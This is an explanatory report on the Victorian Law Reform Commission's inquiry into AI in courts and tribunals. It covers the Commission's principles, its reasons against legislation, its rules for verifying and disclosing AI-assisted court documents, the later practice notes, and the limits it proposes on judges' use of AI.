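# The Victorian Law Reform Commission's inquiry into AI in courts and tribunals

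## What the Commission was asked, whom it heard and what it decided

The Victorian Law Reform Commission reviews the laws of Victoria, Australia, and advises the state government on how to change them. Between May 2024 and late 2025 it conducted the first inquiry by an Australian law reform body into artificial intelligence in courts and tribunals. Its main conclusion is that the courts should govern AI through principles, guidelines and training, and that Parliament should not pass an AI-specific law for them yet. The Commission's *Executive summary* explains that the technology and its use in courts are both still changing, and that few of the people consulted could point to a gap that a new statute would fill. Neither the government nor the courts have to accept the Commission's advice.

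Victoria has a Supreme Court, which includes the Court of Appeal, and below it a County Court, a Magistrates' Court, a Children's Court and a Coroners Court. The Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT) hears matters such as tenancy and planning disputes, less formally than a court does. An independent body, Court Services Victoria, provides all six with administration and technology. The heads of the five courts and VCAT make up most of its governing body, the Courts Council. VCAT was the only tribunal the inquiry covered. The Commission's *Introduction* explains that "tribunal" could have included many other bodies, but the scope was limited to match the council's membership.

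### What counts as AI

The Commission adopted the OECD's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition is broad enough to include ChatGPT, YouTube's video recommendation software and older "expert systems" that follow if-then rules. The Victorian Bar Association told the Commission that the definition was too complex for general use. The Commission kept it, partly because the Australian and Victorian governments already use it, and added narrower terms for the distinctions that matter in court.

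Generative AI, or GenAI, is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. It works by statistical prediction from large amounts of data. It can produce false material that looks real, called a hallucination, such as a court case that does not exist.

Public AI tools are open to anyone, usually over the internet, and their providers may keep or reuse what people type in. Closed AI tools restrict access and keep the information in a controlled environment. A free chatbot and a law firm's own system may use the same underlying model, but a lawyer who pastes a client's statement into the chatbot gives it to an outsider with few limits on its use. The distinction has little to do with accuracy, since closed tools can hallucinate too. Closed systems can also suffer data breaches and cyberattacks, so the Law Institute of Victoria, the solicitors' professional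 body, warned that lawyers should examine any claim that a system is closed. The Supreme Court has since copied the Commission's definitions word for word into a practice note (a court's published statement of how it expects proceedings to be run), according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*.

### The terms of reference and the questions

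Jaclyn Symes, then Attorney-General, referred the matter to the Commission on 8 May 2024. Her terms of reference, which appear in the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, the consultation paper, asked for recommendations on "legislative reform opportunities and principles" for the safe use of AI. She also wanted principles or guidelines that the courts could use later to assess new AI applications. Along the way the Commission had to consider:

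- existing legislation, regulations and common law on which Victoria could build
- the benefits and risks of AI, including risks to accountability, privacy, transparency and the accuracy and security of court records
- public trust in the courts, and their integrity and fairness
- the speed at which the technology changes, and what that means for how far courts should adopt and regulate it
- how comparable jurisdictions regulate AI, including the work under way at the federal level.

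Symes asked for principles from the start, so the Commission only had to decide what to put in them and whether to add legislation.

The Commission published its consultation paper on 16 October 2024 according to its report, or 17 October according to its website. Submissions were due by 12 December, though at least one is dated March 2025. The Commission's own deadline was 31 October 2025, and the report reached Parliament on 3 February 2026.

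The Commission asked 40 questions in its consultation paper. They included whether courts should adopt a definition of AI, whether the eight draft principles, such as fairness, were the right ones, and whether a human rights assessment should precede any use of AI by a court. On transparency, the Commission asked whether a judge should have to disclose more than an administrative officer, and who should be able to contest an AI decision. It also asked about dedicated guidelines for judges, and whether guidelines for litigants and their lawyers should require them to disclose their use of AI, and in what form. Question 7 was whether to prohibit some uses outright "at this stage". Question 12, which is central to much of the later argument, was whether principles were enough without guidelines or other regulation.

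### Who answered

The Commission received 29 submissions and held 49 consultations with 52 individuals and organisations. Most of the institutions with a direct stake took part, including the Victorian courts, VCAT, Court Services Victoria, prosecutors, the professional bodies for solicitors and barristers, and the state's privacy and public records offices. Legal academics, human rights organisations and Microsoft also contributed, and 15 community legal centres, which give free legal help, attended a workshop. The regulator of Victorian lawyers shared findings from a 2025 survey of 1,887 practising certificate holders, just over a third of whom used AI in their work. In the Commission's *Preface*, the chairs thank expert advisers from a national research centre on automated decision-making.

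This is good evidence about some things, because the courts know better than anyone whether their existing powers let them make rules about AI, and community legal centres see which clients struggle with online forms. It is much weaker evidence about how often AI has caused harm in Victorian courts, or whether guidelines reduce that harm. The Commission's *Opportunities and risks of AI* notes that some of the opportunities participants described were hypothetical or came from courts elsewhere. People also chose to take part, so "broad support" for a proposal means that nobody who responded opposed it. Self-represented litigants (those who run a case without a lawyer) perhaps have the most to gain or lose from a chatbot, but they appear in the Commission's account of its consultations mainly through the organisations that assist them, and the lawyer survey could not reach them.

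### The eight principles

The final list is in the Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*. In practical terms, they require the following.

1. Impartiality and fairness: AI must not undermine human rights, in particular equality before the law and the right to a fair hearing. Courts and others take reasonable steps, from a system's design to its retirement, to stop it from creating or worsening bias.
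2. Accountability and independence: courts document who answers for each AI system, and their use of AI must not compromise judicial independence. Anyone who relies on an AI output, whether a lawyer, a judge or a registry officer, checks it first and remains responsible for the work.
3. Transparency and open justice: courts are open about the AI they use. Court users, meaning anyone who brings material to a court, should be ready to disclose their own use if the court asks.
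4. Contestability and procedural fairness: if AI makes or materially influences a decision, the court notifies anyone whose rights the decision significantly affects, in terms that person can understand, and provides for human oversight. Parties can also examine and challenge AI evidence.
5. Privacy and data security: courts protect personal data from collection to disposal, and enter no non-public information into public AI tools.
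6. Access to justice: courts choose tools that disadvantaged people can use, and keep a human being available for those who cannot or will not use them. They also respect Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the right of Indigenous people to exercise ownership over data about them.
7. Efficiency and effectiveness: a tool should improve services or outcomes, and savings of time or money must not come at the expense of a fair process. The assessment includes social and environmental costs.
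8. Human oversight and monitoring: courts test a system before use and keep checking it afterwards, more closely where the risk is higher.

The Supreme Court pointed out that these principles will not be equally relevant to everything a court does. Courts run buildings, list cases and decide them, and a principle that matters a great deal for one of these functions may hardly matter for another.

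### How the submissions changed the drafts

After consultation, the Commission renamed only the seventh principle, but it considerably changed the wording under the headings from the drafts in its *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*.

The first draft principle required AI systems to be "fair and equitable". Academics at the University of New South Wales objected that most people agree AI should be fair but few can define what fairness requires. The Commission addressed this by tying the principle to rights that already exist in Victorian law, a change visibly influenced by the submission from Monash University's Castan Centre for Human Rights Law.

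Castan, Grant and Walker (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, began from the state's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006. The Charter binds public authorities, which include courts when they act administratively, as they do when setting a policy on the use of AI. A court that sets one must therefore act compatibly with human rights and give them proper consideration, with or without an AI law. From this, Castan, Grant and Walker concluded that courts should treat the people affected as rights holders and design AI systems with them. They gave the example of self-represented litigants, to whom a judge already owes some advice and assistance so that they can participate effectively in the hearing. Over-reliance on automated outputs could interfere with that duty, particularly where a litigant has a disability.

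In its final form, the first principle names the two Charter rights on which this argument is based, and the Commission's *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI in courts* advises courts to take a human rights approach to AI in general. The argument is limited, however, because it is unsettled how far the Charter binds courts when they are judging a case rather than administering one. Courts have generally taken a middle position, applying only the rights that relate to the proceeding itself.

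A second argument from Monash was less successful. Castan and colleagues warned that Victoria's civil courts collect so little usable data about their cases that nobody may be able to measure how AI affects them. The Commission accepted that a human rights approach involves collecting data, but its 30 recommendations include none for better case data. This seems a real omission in a scheme that relies on monitoring.

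In the Commission's draft, judicial independence appeared in the text of the first principle, while the second had "independence" in its title but dealt only with accountability. The Human Rights Law Centre wanted judicial officers to keep ultimate authority over AI decisions. A joint submission from Justice Connect and the Federation of Community Legal Centres, reflecting the views of 20 legal centres, proposed wording that left responsibility for final rulings with judges, magistrates and tribunal members. The Commission moved judicial independence to the second principle, which now plainly protects it. It left the question of what judges may do with AI to its guidelines, where it recommends banning AI from judicial decision-making.

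The duty to notify people is also new. The draft fourth principle gave people affected by AI a way to challenge it, but they are unlikely to do so if they do not know that a court used it. Notice matters most for administrative decisions, such as the automated listing of cases, because the Commission would keep AI out of judicial decisions. The Commission points to Poland, where an AI system for allocating cases has faced a legal challenge over its opacity, errors and potential for manipulation.

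The Commission included Indigenous Data Sovereignty in its sixth principle at the request of community legal centres, which noted that the Victorian Government had already committed to it. Staff of Victoria Legal Aid, the state's main legal aid provider, spoke of a long history of data being used to harm and misrepresent First Nations people. In practice, a court would bring in Indigenous expertise before training or testing a system on data about First Nations people.

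The seventh principle changed most. The draft directed courts to "consider and adopt" AI systems that demonstrably save time and reduce costs. Justice Connect and the Federation of Community Legal Centres asked the Commission to replace efficiency with the public interest, which for them included environmental harm and whether a tool met a genuine need. The regulator of lawyers wanted efficiency to mean better outcomes as well as lower costs. The Commission kept efficiency, which the Civil Procedure Act already requires of the courts, and added effectiveness and environmental impact. The Supreme Court, by contrast, had wanted the principles to account for the risks of not adopting AI, such as continuing human error. The report calls inaction a significant risk, but the text of the principles does not mention it.

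The redrafting removed some useful detail from the principles. Under the first draft principle, courts were to find out who designed a tool, why, and on what data. The third called for information on data and methodology to be readily available. The final versions refer to "reasonable steps" and "relevant information". A vendor that prefers not to explain its product would probably find these easier to accept, unless the courts restore the detail in their own procedures.

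Some participants wanted to add public trust as a ninth principle. Others saw it as the result the eight principles should produce together, and the Commission agreed with them. In Recommendation 4, the Commission therefore asks Victoria's courts and VCAT to adopt the principles, apply them "where relevant" when making decisions about AI, and treat public trust as the overall objective.

### Why there is no AI law

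The Commission's best-known argument against legislation is that it would lag behind the technology, because the tools may change in the time Parliament takes to amend a statute.

Participants could not say specifically what a statute should contain because they had no particular AI tool to consider. The Magistrates' Court thought the Criminal Procedure Act, the Civil Procedure Act and the Sentencing Act might need amendment some day. VCAT noted that the law requires a "person" to convene certain conferences, which could become a problem if AI ever helped to run them.

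The courts can also act without Parliament by making their own procedural rules and issuing practice notes. The Supreme Court preferred practice notes and guidelines because it can introduce them quickly. The County Court suggested an amendment to make clear that its rule-making power extends to emerging technologies. Legislating on AI could also raise separation-of-powers concerns, and the Supreme Court told the Commission that it would be wary of any AI law that curtailed the judicial process.

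The argument that legislation would lag behind technology works well against a law that regulates particular technologies, but less well against a general one. The Commission itself relies on Victoria's privacy statutes and the Charter, which are technology-neutral and were drafted without today's AI in mind. A short Act requiring courts to notify people of AI-influenced decisions would not obviously go out of date when the next model appears. Parliament can also act quickly when the need is plain, as it did in legislating for the use of technology in courts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The absence of identified gaps, together with the courts' existing powers, seems a stronger reason to wait than the risk of lag.

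The Human Technology Institute, a research body, objected that principles alone may not change behaviour. It was also the only participant to see a future role for legislation in setting out what judges may and may not do with AI. The Commission's *Australian and global AI regulation* sets out the case against voluntary measures, which is that nobody can enforce them, compliance will be incomplete, and the worst actors are the most likely to claim that they comply. Guidelines may also multiply until people no longer know which ones apply.

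The Commission replies that its principles will not stand alone, because courts are to build them into guidelines, staff policies and training. That is a fair answer where court users are concerned. A practice note is not enforceable in the way a statute is, but a lawyer who ignores one may be penalised in costs or in how the court manages the case. The answer is less convincing for the courts themselves, which would adopt the principles, decide where they are relevant and check their own compliance, with little outside pressure beyond the Charter, judicial review and public opinion. Judicial independence is a good reason for that arrangement, but the principles' effect on courts would depend heavily on how seriously each court takes the task.

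The Commission did not permanently rule out legislation. It expects that some areas, such as evidence law, may need reform later, and recommends that a court-led group keep the Evidence Act under review.

### The national approach and the government's silence

Under Recommendation 1, the Victorian Government should work with the Australian Government and the other states and territories towards a consistent national approach to AI regulation, taking care that any reform preserves judicial independence. The Constitution limits how far the Australian Government can direct state courts, but that government can regulate the companies that make AI tools. For example, if national law required developers of legal research products to meet safety standards, Victorian courts would benefit without the Australian Government directing judges.

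That national approach was still unclear when the Commission reported. In September 2024 the Australian Government had proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, and two months later a Senate committee recommended legislation covering the whole economy. By August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was advising the government to pause work on the safeguards until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The Australian Government (2026) published its response to the Senate committee in March.

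The Victorian Government does not appear to have responded formally to the Commission's report. The Commission's project page, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026), listed no response as of 26 June 2026, almost five months after the report was tabled. Meanwhile, four courts issued formal AI guidance within four months of tabling, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*, which describes the Commission's principles as the foundation for that guidance. This supports the claim that courts can move faster than Parliament, but it is too soon to know whether the guidance has changed what lawyers and litigants file.

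## Using AI to prepare submissions, statements and expert reports

On 6 May 2024, two days before the Commission received its terms of reference, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2024) issued guidelines on AI for lawyers and self-represented litigants. The court said that GenAI is not a legal research tool, and that specialised legal products appeared more reliable than general ones. It asked court users to check AI-generated text, and encouraged them to tell each other and the court about their use of AI where appropriate. The County Court adopted the guidelines in July 2024, but the Magistrates' Court, Children's Court, Coroners Court and VCAT did not.

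Only 29.1% of respondents to the legal regulator's 2025 survey, the Victorian Lawyer Census, had read the courts' guidance on AI, according to the Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*. Yet 80.3% agreed that insufficient guidance was a risk of using AI in legal practice. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least half saw a lack of guidance as a risk without having read what the courts had published. Almost all respondents (96%) said their professional duties cover AI, but 45% worked somewhere without an AI policy to help them apply those duties.

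In *Promoting awareness and education to support safe use of AI*, the Commission concluded that guidelines will not be useful without education and training. These should show court users how the guidelines apply to them. The Commission also thought more lawyers might notice the guidelines if the courts reissued them as a practice note, but it left that choice to the courts.

The Commission recommended that the Supreme Court expand its guidelines and that the other courts and VCAT then adopt them. The expanded guidelines would include the Commission's definitions and eight principles, and would cover civil and criminal cases, and witnesses as well as lawyers and litigants. The Office of Public Prosecutions favoured a single set of guidelines because cases move between courts, along with their expert reports. The Magistrates' Court was more cautious because it hears so many cases that even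 a small extra step adds up. The Commission would therefore allow local changes, coordinated through the Courts Council.

### Submissions and the five checks

A submission is a party's argument on the facts and the law. The Commission would let court users prepare one with GenAI, subject to five checks that it took from a guide by the Supreme Court of Singapore:

1. Fact-check and proofread the generated text.
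2. Edit and adapt it to suit the case.
3. Verify that every case, statute, textbook or article exists and supports the point for which the draft cites it, and that every quotation is accurate.
4. Do this with a source known to be accurate, such as AustLII, a free online database of Australian law.
5. Do not ask an AI tool, whether the same one or another, to confirm any of it.

The fifth check matters because asking the chatbot is the easiest way to check a citation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) lists, among the technology's known faults, that it may confirm wrong information as accurate when a user asks.

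In a hypothetical building dispute, a solicitor uses a GenAI tool to draft a submission that cites twelve cases. Two of the cases do not exist, and the draft misquotes a third.

- On the first check, she compares the draft with her file and corrects the date of the contract.
- On the second, she cuts a general passage about negligence, because her client is suing only for breach of contract.
- On the third, she looks for all twelve cases and finds ten. She reads the ten and discovers that one quoted sentence appears nowhere in the judgment.
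- The fourth check determines where she looks. She uses AustLII, because a blog or a search engine's summary might repeat the error.
- The fifth rules out a shortcut. Had she asked the tool whether the twelve cases were real, it might have vouched for all of them.

She corrects the quotation and deletes the two false citations, which leaves two of her arguments without authority. She has to find real cases to support them or drop them. If she asks the tool to fill the gaps, she has to run all five checks again on the new text.

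A similar problem arose in *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, a criminal case in the Supreme Court. A defence lawyer used AI to help prepare joint submissions, and the prosecution agreed to them before filing. The submissions cited non-existent cases and contained made-up quotations. The court let the lawyer revise them, but the revised documents referred to non-existent legislation. Justice Elliott held that lawyers may not use AI unless they independently and thoroughly verify what it produces. He also called it essential that all litigants and practitioners follow the court's guidelines.

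The case raises doubts about any scheme that relies on people checking their own work, because the false material got past lawyers on both sides and more of it appeared after the court had pointed out the problem. In the census of lawyers, 76.1% of respondents compared AI output with other sources for legal accuracy, but just under half checked specifically for hallucinations.

The Commission wanted the guidelines to warn court users what may follow if they rely on unverified output. A court or VCAT may:

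- refer a lawyer to the legal regulator for breach of professional obligations
- order the lawyer personally to pay the costs that the other side incurred as a result
- warn a self-represented litigant, or disregard the affected parts of the submission
- direct a litigant to the relevant guidelines or practice note.

### Litigants without lawyers

The inquiry's best evidence that GenAI can help people without lawyers is an account from a representative of the Federal Circuit and Family Court. A self-represented man with limited reading and writing skills could not produce an acceptable statement of claim, despite many chances to redraft it. He then used ChatGPT, told the court he had done so, and filed a statement that was readable and structured enough to meet the initial threshold. Without it, the court might have struck out his claim.

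This is only one anecdote, about a task that suits the technology because the man knew what had happened to him and could tell whether the text was right. He would have found a page of case law much harder to check. Self-represented litigants do file hallucinated cases, and Judge Porter, dealing with one such document, said that these litigants do not get "a free pass". He expected that, as public awareness grows, filing such material recklessly could one day amount to contempt of court.

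The Law Institute of Victoria and the legal regulator wanted the guidelines to treat self-represented litigants separately. Most of the courts wanted the same rules for everyone, and the County Court doubted that it could justify holding parties to different standards. The Commission agreed with the courts but added reminders for lawyers about their professional duties.

Applying the same rules to everyone seems right, but they are harder for people without lawyers to follow. Anyone can search AustLII to see whether a case exists, but many people without lawyers lack the skills to decide whether it supports a legal argument. South Australia's courts publish separate GenAI information for self-represented litigants alongside their general guidelines, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance.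 Victoria could do the same without lowering the standard.

### Should people have to disclose their use of AI?

VCAT's preliminary view was that, for now, everyone should disclose any use of GenAI in submissions, affidavits or evidence. The Victorian Bar Association wanted compulsory disclosure for submissions and a certificate that the author had verified the content. InTouch, which helps migrant women facing family violence, thought disclosure might prompt someone to help a person whose first language is not English. Of the lawyers in the census, 68% agreed that lawyers should have to disclose their use of AI in litigation.

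The Supreme Court saw no need for disclosure of AI use or certification in submissions, because what matters is whether the submissions are accurate and helpful. The County Court added that judges can test a submission by discussing it in court. The Coroners Court would encourage disclosure without requiring it.

The Commission recommended against compulsory disclosure of AI use. GenAI is now part of products such as Word and Google, so people may use it without knowing and break the rule by accident. Others would disclose everything to be safe, and judges would learn nothing from seeing the same declaration on every document. A declaration also does not show whether the citations are real. The Commission preferred to tell people how to check their work and remind them that the court can ask about their use of AI. If asked, they should be able to identify the parts that AI produced and explain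 how they verified them.

The argument about ubiquity is strong against a blanket disclosure rule but weaker against a narrow one, such as a duty to disclose when GenAI has supplied legal authorities. Asking about AI use afterwards also works only if somebody is suspicious. In *GR*, a declaration of AI use on the joint submissions might have led the prosecution to look up the cases before agreeing to them. Anyone who must be ready to identify AI-generated passages also has to keep track of them, which is much of the work of disclosing them.

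### Witness statements and character references

A submission is argument, and the other side can answer it using published law. A witness statement is supposed to contain what one person saw or knows, so checking it against a database does not help much.

Participants worried that witnesses may defer to wording a tool suggests, and that this wording may then alter their memory of events. Fluent text can also hide that someone does not understand the proceedings or needs support, which is a particular risk for people with disabilities. An advocacy group for people with intellectual disabilities said that telling another human being what happened can itself be part of receiving justice.

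Lawyers have long drafted their clients' statements, sometimes in words the client would never use. The Supreme Court and Eastern Community Legal Centre both said that this problem predates AI. Professor Michael Legg, a legal academic, replied that lawyers, unlike chatbots, owe duties of honesty and candour when they draft.

The Commission considered the existing safeguards for affidavits adequate. A person who makes an affidavit swears or affirms that it is true, risks a perjury charge if it is false, and may face cross-examination. But some documents do not need an oath, including character references, which an offender's friends or relatives may write to help the court decide on a sentence. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Khan*, Justice Mossop gave little weight to a reference from the offender's brother because it appeared to have been generated by a program such as ChatGPT.

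Under Recommendation 9, anyone who makes a witness statement, character reference or similar document must verify that it is accurate and represents their view. If no oath or equivalent already applies, they do this in a short declaration at the end. The author does not have to mention AI. Ian Freckelton, a barrister and professor, supported the idea, arguing that people may get help with a document if they take responsibility for every word. The Commission suggested that Parliament might later add a similar requirement for character references to the Sentencing Act.

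The declaration is a simple way to fill a gap, and it also covers references drafted by a relative. It would probably help less when someone signs a polished statement without fully understanding it, because they may sign the declaration the same way.

### Expert reports

The Commission did support compulsory disclosure for experts. The difference makes sense because a judge can look up a case but cannot easily tell how a forensic scientist's software reached its result. Experts may also rely on AI that generates no text, such as a predictive algorithm, so the rules for them have to cover more than GenAI.

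The Supreme Court had already addressed experts' use of AI in its practice note on expert evidence in criminal trials, which the County Court has also approved. An expert who used AI to help generate or express an opinion must disclose that in the report and identify any biases that may affect the AI's content. The expert must also describe whether and how anyone has validated the method behind the opinion. The Commission recommended aligning the Expert Witness Code of Conduct, which applies in civil trials, with these rules on AI. It also wanted the court-user guidelines to refer experts to both documents.

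The word "express" may be too broad. It could cover a spelling or grammar tool, and the County Court saw little value in disclosing the use of those. The court wanted to know when AI had analysed data or formed part of the basis for an opinion. The Commission noted the risk of over-disclosure and suggested refining the wording later if necessary. The duty to identify "any possible biases" may be harder to meet, since an expert who uses a commercial product may know very little about its training data.

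### The stricter approach in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued its practice note on GenAI in November 2024 and amended it the following January. It allows GenAI for written submissions, but the author must verify in the document itself that the citations exist and are accurate and relevant. Nobody may use GenAI to write an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, and each of these documents must include a statement that nobody did. Experts need the court's permission before using GenAI to draft a report.

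People may still use GenAI for preparatory work such as chronologies and document summaries, and the court may allow further uses in exceptional cases. The practice note also does not cover some common tools, including search engines and transcription and translation software. The state's civil and administrative tribunal, NCAT, based its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) on the court's practice note, with some changes to suit its cases.

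The Victorian Bar Association wanted similar bans, and particular caution in criminal cases. A ban gives witnesses a clear instruction and protects their own words more directly than a declaration does. But it would do little to help someone like the man with the ChatGPT claim write his affidavit, and it is hard to enforce when people may not recognise the software they use as GenAI. Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms, objected that if experts disclose how they used AI, the time and money spent applying for permission are out of proportion to the risk. The Commission also saw a problem with listing exempt tools, since New South Wales had already needed to update its list. By June 2026 the practice note was under review, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession.

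### Deepfakes and the Evidence Act

None of these rules deals directly with a party who submits a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated recording or image. The Evidence Act 2008 governs that, and the Commission did not propose to amend it. Its general reason for not proposing legislation, that no gaps had been identified, also applied here. The Act already allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead substantially outweighs its value.

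The Commission wants a court-led group to keep the Act under review and report to the Chief Justice every year. The group could examine section 146, which lets a court presume that a machine produced its usual output correctly unless evidence raises a doubt. That presumption is reasonable for a photocopier, but less so for a GenAI tool that usually gives a sound answer and occasionally invents one.

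One court in the United States allowed an AI avatar of a dead man to read a victim impact statement that his family had written. Another stopped a self-represented litigant from using an avatar to present his argument. The Commission thought Victorian law was unlikely to permit either use, because the relevant provisions require a "person". However, a court can give directions about how a deaf or mute witness gives evidence, and those directions might one day include help from AI.

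### The 2026 practice notes

On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) replaced its guidelines with a practice note, SC Gen 25. Court users may prepare any court document with AI if they follow the note. The court adopted the Commission's five checks almost word for word and applied them to all GenAI material that people submit, whereas the Commission had proposed them only for submissions. It also added a sensible exception to the fifth check, so that users may check GenAI content against original source material stored inside a GenAI tool. A lawyer whose research product includes both a chatbot and a library of judgments can therefore read the judgment there.

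SC Gen 25 departs from the Commission's model in one important respect. It does not require a signed verification on character references and other unsworn statements, so it leaves open the gap that Recommendation 9 was meant to fill. Witnesses must still finalise documents in a form that reflects their own knowledge and words. The court also dropped its earlier encouragement to disclose AI use voluntarily, but it can ask for details, and users must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts.

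The County Court followed in June with a similar practice note, which included the rule against using one AI tool to check another and the warning that lawyers may have to pay costs personally. Hall & Wilcox reported at the time that the change to the Expert Witness Code of Conduct had not yet been made.

The Federal Court of Australia had taken a middle course on disclosure in April. It does not require a general declaration for submissions, but the person responsible for a document must have confirmed that its authorities exist and support the argument. For evidence, people must disclose GenAI if they used it to analyse information on which a witness relies, to create images or recordings, or in any other way that might affect whether the evidence is admitted or how the court uses it. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and briefly explains where and how they used GenAI. This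 answers much of the Commission's worry about box-ticking, because people need to disclose only uses that could change the value of the evidence. The same rule would also have suited Victoria's witness statements better than no rule on disclosure.

The Commission had asked Victoria's Chief Justice to consider seeking national consistency through the Council of Chief Justices. In a speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) in May, Chief Justice Richard Niall called consistency desirable but expected it to be "an organic process". He described the guidance from Australian courts as reasonably consistent for the most part.

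AI guidance still differs across Victoria's courts and VCAT. VCAT has its own practice note, which applies to all its proceedings and, according to VCAT's *Practice notes*, covers when people should disclose their use of GenAI. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession listed no AI guidance from the Magistrates' Court, Children's Court or Coroners Court as of 9 June 2026. Many criminal cases begin in the Magistrates' Court and continue in the County Court, so a lawyer could have a detailed AI practice note to follow only once the case reaches the County Court.

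## What judges and tribunal members may do with AI

Under the Commission's proposed rule, judicial officers "must not delegate their decision-making authority to AI", but may use it to support their functions if they continue "to turn their minds to the evidence and submissions before them" when they form their reasons and decide the case. Recommendations 13 and 14 each set out half of this rule, and the Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* suggests wording for the courts. The rule would cover magistrates, coroners and judicial registrars as well as judges, and the President of VCAT would issue matching guidelines for tribunal members.

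Everyone who addressed the ban supported it, but they disagreed about what it should cover. The Victorian Bar Association wanted judges not to use GenAI to analyse evidence or to write, edit or proof judgments. The state's Information Commissioner would have prohibited AI even for supplying material that a judge uses to reach a decision. The Supreme Court opposed any restriction on AI that supports decision-making. Ian Freckelton thought it unrealistic to expect judges not to use AI, and cared more about whether the judge had personally engaged with every relevant part of the case. The Commission's wording is closest to his view.

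### Which reasons would survive better AI

Some of the reasons for the ban depend on how good the tools are. Current systems make errors, hallucinate and reproduce biases in their training data, and better systems may do less of each. The Commission also feared that a model trained on past judgments would repeat them, and the common law would stop adapting to new values. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, illustrates this in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) with the Mabo case, in which the High Court rethought how Australian law applied to colonial settlement instead of following precedent. The example suits the High Court better than it suits a magistrate hearing a routine traffic charge, who seldom needs to rethink the law. A future model might also be better at identifying when a precedent should be overruled.

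Stephen Gageler, Chief Justice of Australia's highest court, the High Court, expects AI to improve rapidly. According to Capital Brief's *High Court chief justice warns AI poses an 'existential' threat*, he thinks AI is forcing courts to reconsider the role of a judge. In July 2025 he said that a model given the law reports could probably produce what looked like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. He had little doubt that "either now, or within two years" its predictive power would approach or surpass an individual judge's. If he is right, a ban based only on AI's inaccuracy may not last long.

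Bennett Moses had already argued that accuracy is not enough, in a 2023 talk published as *Artificial intelligence: affordances and limits in the context of judging* (2024). On her account, a judge exercises judgment, which differs from predicting who will win and from simulating the text of a decision, and the way a judge reaches a decision matters as much as the outcome. A perfect forecast might show that a losing party was always likely to lose, but it would not mean that anyone had considered her argument.

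The duty to give reasons puts much of this into law. Reasons let the parties see whether the judge understood their arguments, and let an appeal court look for mistakes. In *DPP v Harika*, Justice Gillard held that the duty exists to make judicial officers consider the issues. A flawless judgment written by AI would not show that the judge had done so. Victoria's Chief Justice, Richard Niall, said in a September 2025 speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria that typing out the facts and background is part of how many judges digest a case and work out their reasoning.

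AI tools could also compromise judicial independence, even if they became more accurate. The companies that build them make design choices that could influence decisions, and may keep those choices secret. Justice Perry of the Federal Court has also warned that foreign states could interfere through privately developed tools. A system that the courts built and controlled would remove much of this risk. The concern also applies, though less strongly, to the supportive uses that the Commission would allow, because a company whose product selects what goes into a summary has some influence over what the judge notices.

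Public acceptance probably depends partly on accuracy. In a May 2026 speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria, Niall cited a 2025 American survey in which 51% of respondents agreed that AI would hurt state courts by increasing the risk of mistakes and making decisions harder to trust. Another 31% thought it would make courts more efficient. Niall expected similar views in Victoria. Because the survey combined mistakes and trust in one statement, the results don't show how many people would still object to an AI that made fewer mistakes than a judge. Neilson (2026) reported in August, in *'Work with the grain'*, that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has argued that public confidence is a reason to embrace AI. Vos has not argued for replacing judges, though, and Niall cited him as doubting that a machine could count as an independent and impartial tribunal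 under European human rights law.

Niall holds that people should find the facts, exercise discretion and produce the reasons, whatever AI becomes capable of. He accepted that AI might one day judge a witness's truthfulness more accurately than a person can, but doubted that anyone would be comfortable giving it that task when the stakes are so high. This is the hardest part of the argument to defend, because high stakes also make accuracy more important, and a defendant whom a jury wrongly disbelieved might have preferred to be assessed by AI. Bennett Moses would answer that a judge is subject to the same law as everyone else and could in principle be prosecuted, while sending an AI system to jail is meaningless. That is a good reason to want a person responsible for the decision, but it does not settle how much help that person may take from AI.

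### Where supportive use ends

The Commission explained how its rule would apply to particular tasks, but recommended that the guidelines not list those tasks, because a list would quickly become outdated. New South Wales took a stricter approach in November 2024 in its *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which apply to GenAI in all the state's courts.

| Task | The Commission's view | New South Wales |
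|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Supportive, preferably with specialised closed tools; complex research needs caution | Open to judges for secondary research, if they verify the results and do not give up traditional methods |
| Chronologies and summaries | Supportive | No specific rule, but judges should not use GenAI to analyse evidence for a judgment |
| Grammar and readability | Supportive | Off limits for draft judgments |
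| Restructuring or reframing text | Needs caution | Off limits for draft judgments |
| Comments on a draft | Off limits | Off limits for draft judgments |
| Prediction and evaluation | Off limits | Off limits for assessing evidence or forming reasons |
| Writing a whole judgment | Off limits | Off limits |

The Commission's categories overlap in places. It described "complex single-issue research" as supportive but advised caution with "complex research", without explaining the difference. It quoted a United Nations expert who considered it extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that can interfere in their decisions.

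The Commission's least convincing distinction is between improving a draft's wording, which its categories would seem to allow, and commenting on the draft, which they would seem to prevent. Improving the wording can be the riskier use. If a judge has written that a witness was "mistaken" and an AI tool suggests "unreliable" because it reads better, the edit makes the finding about the witness harsher. If the tool instead points out that the draft dates the same meeting to March in one paragraph and April in another, the judge still goes back to the evidence and corrects the date.

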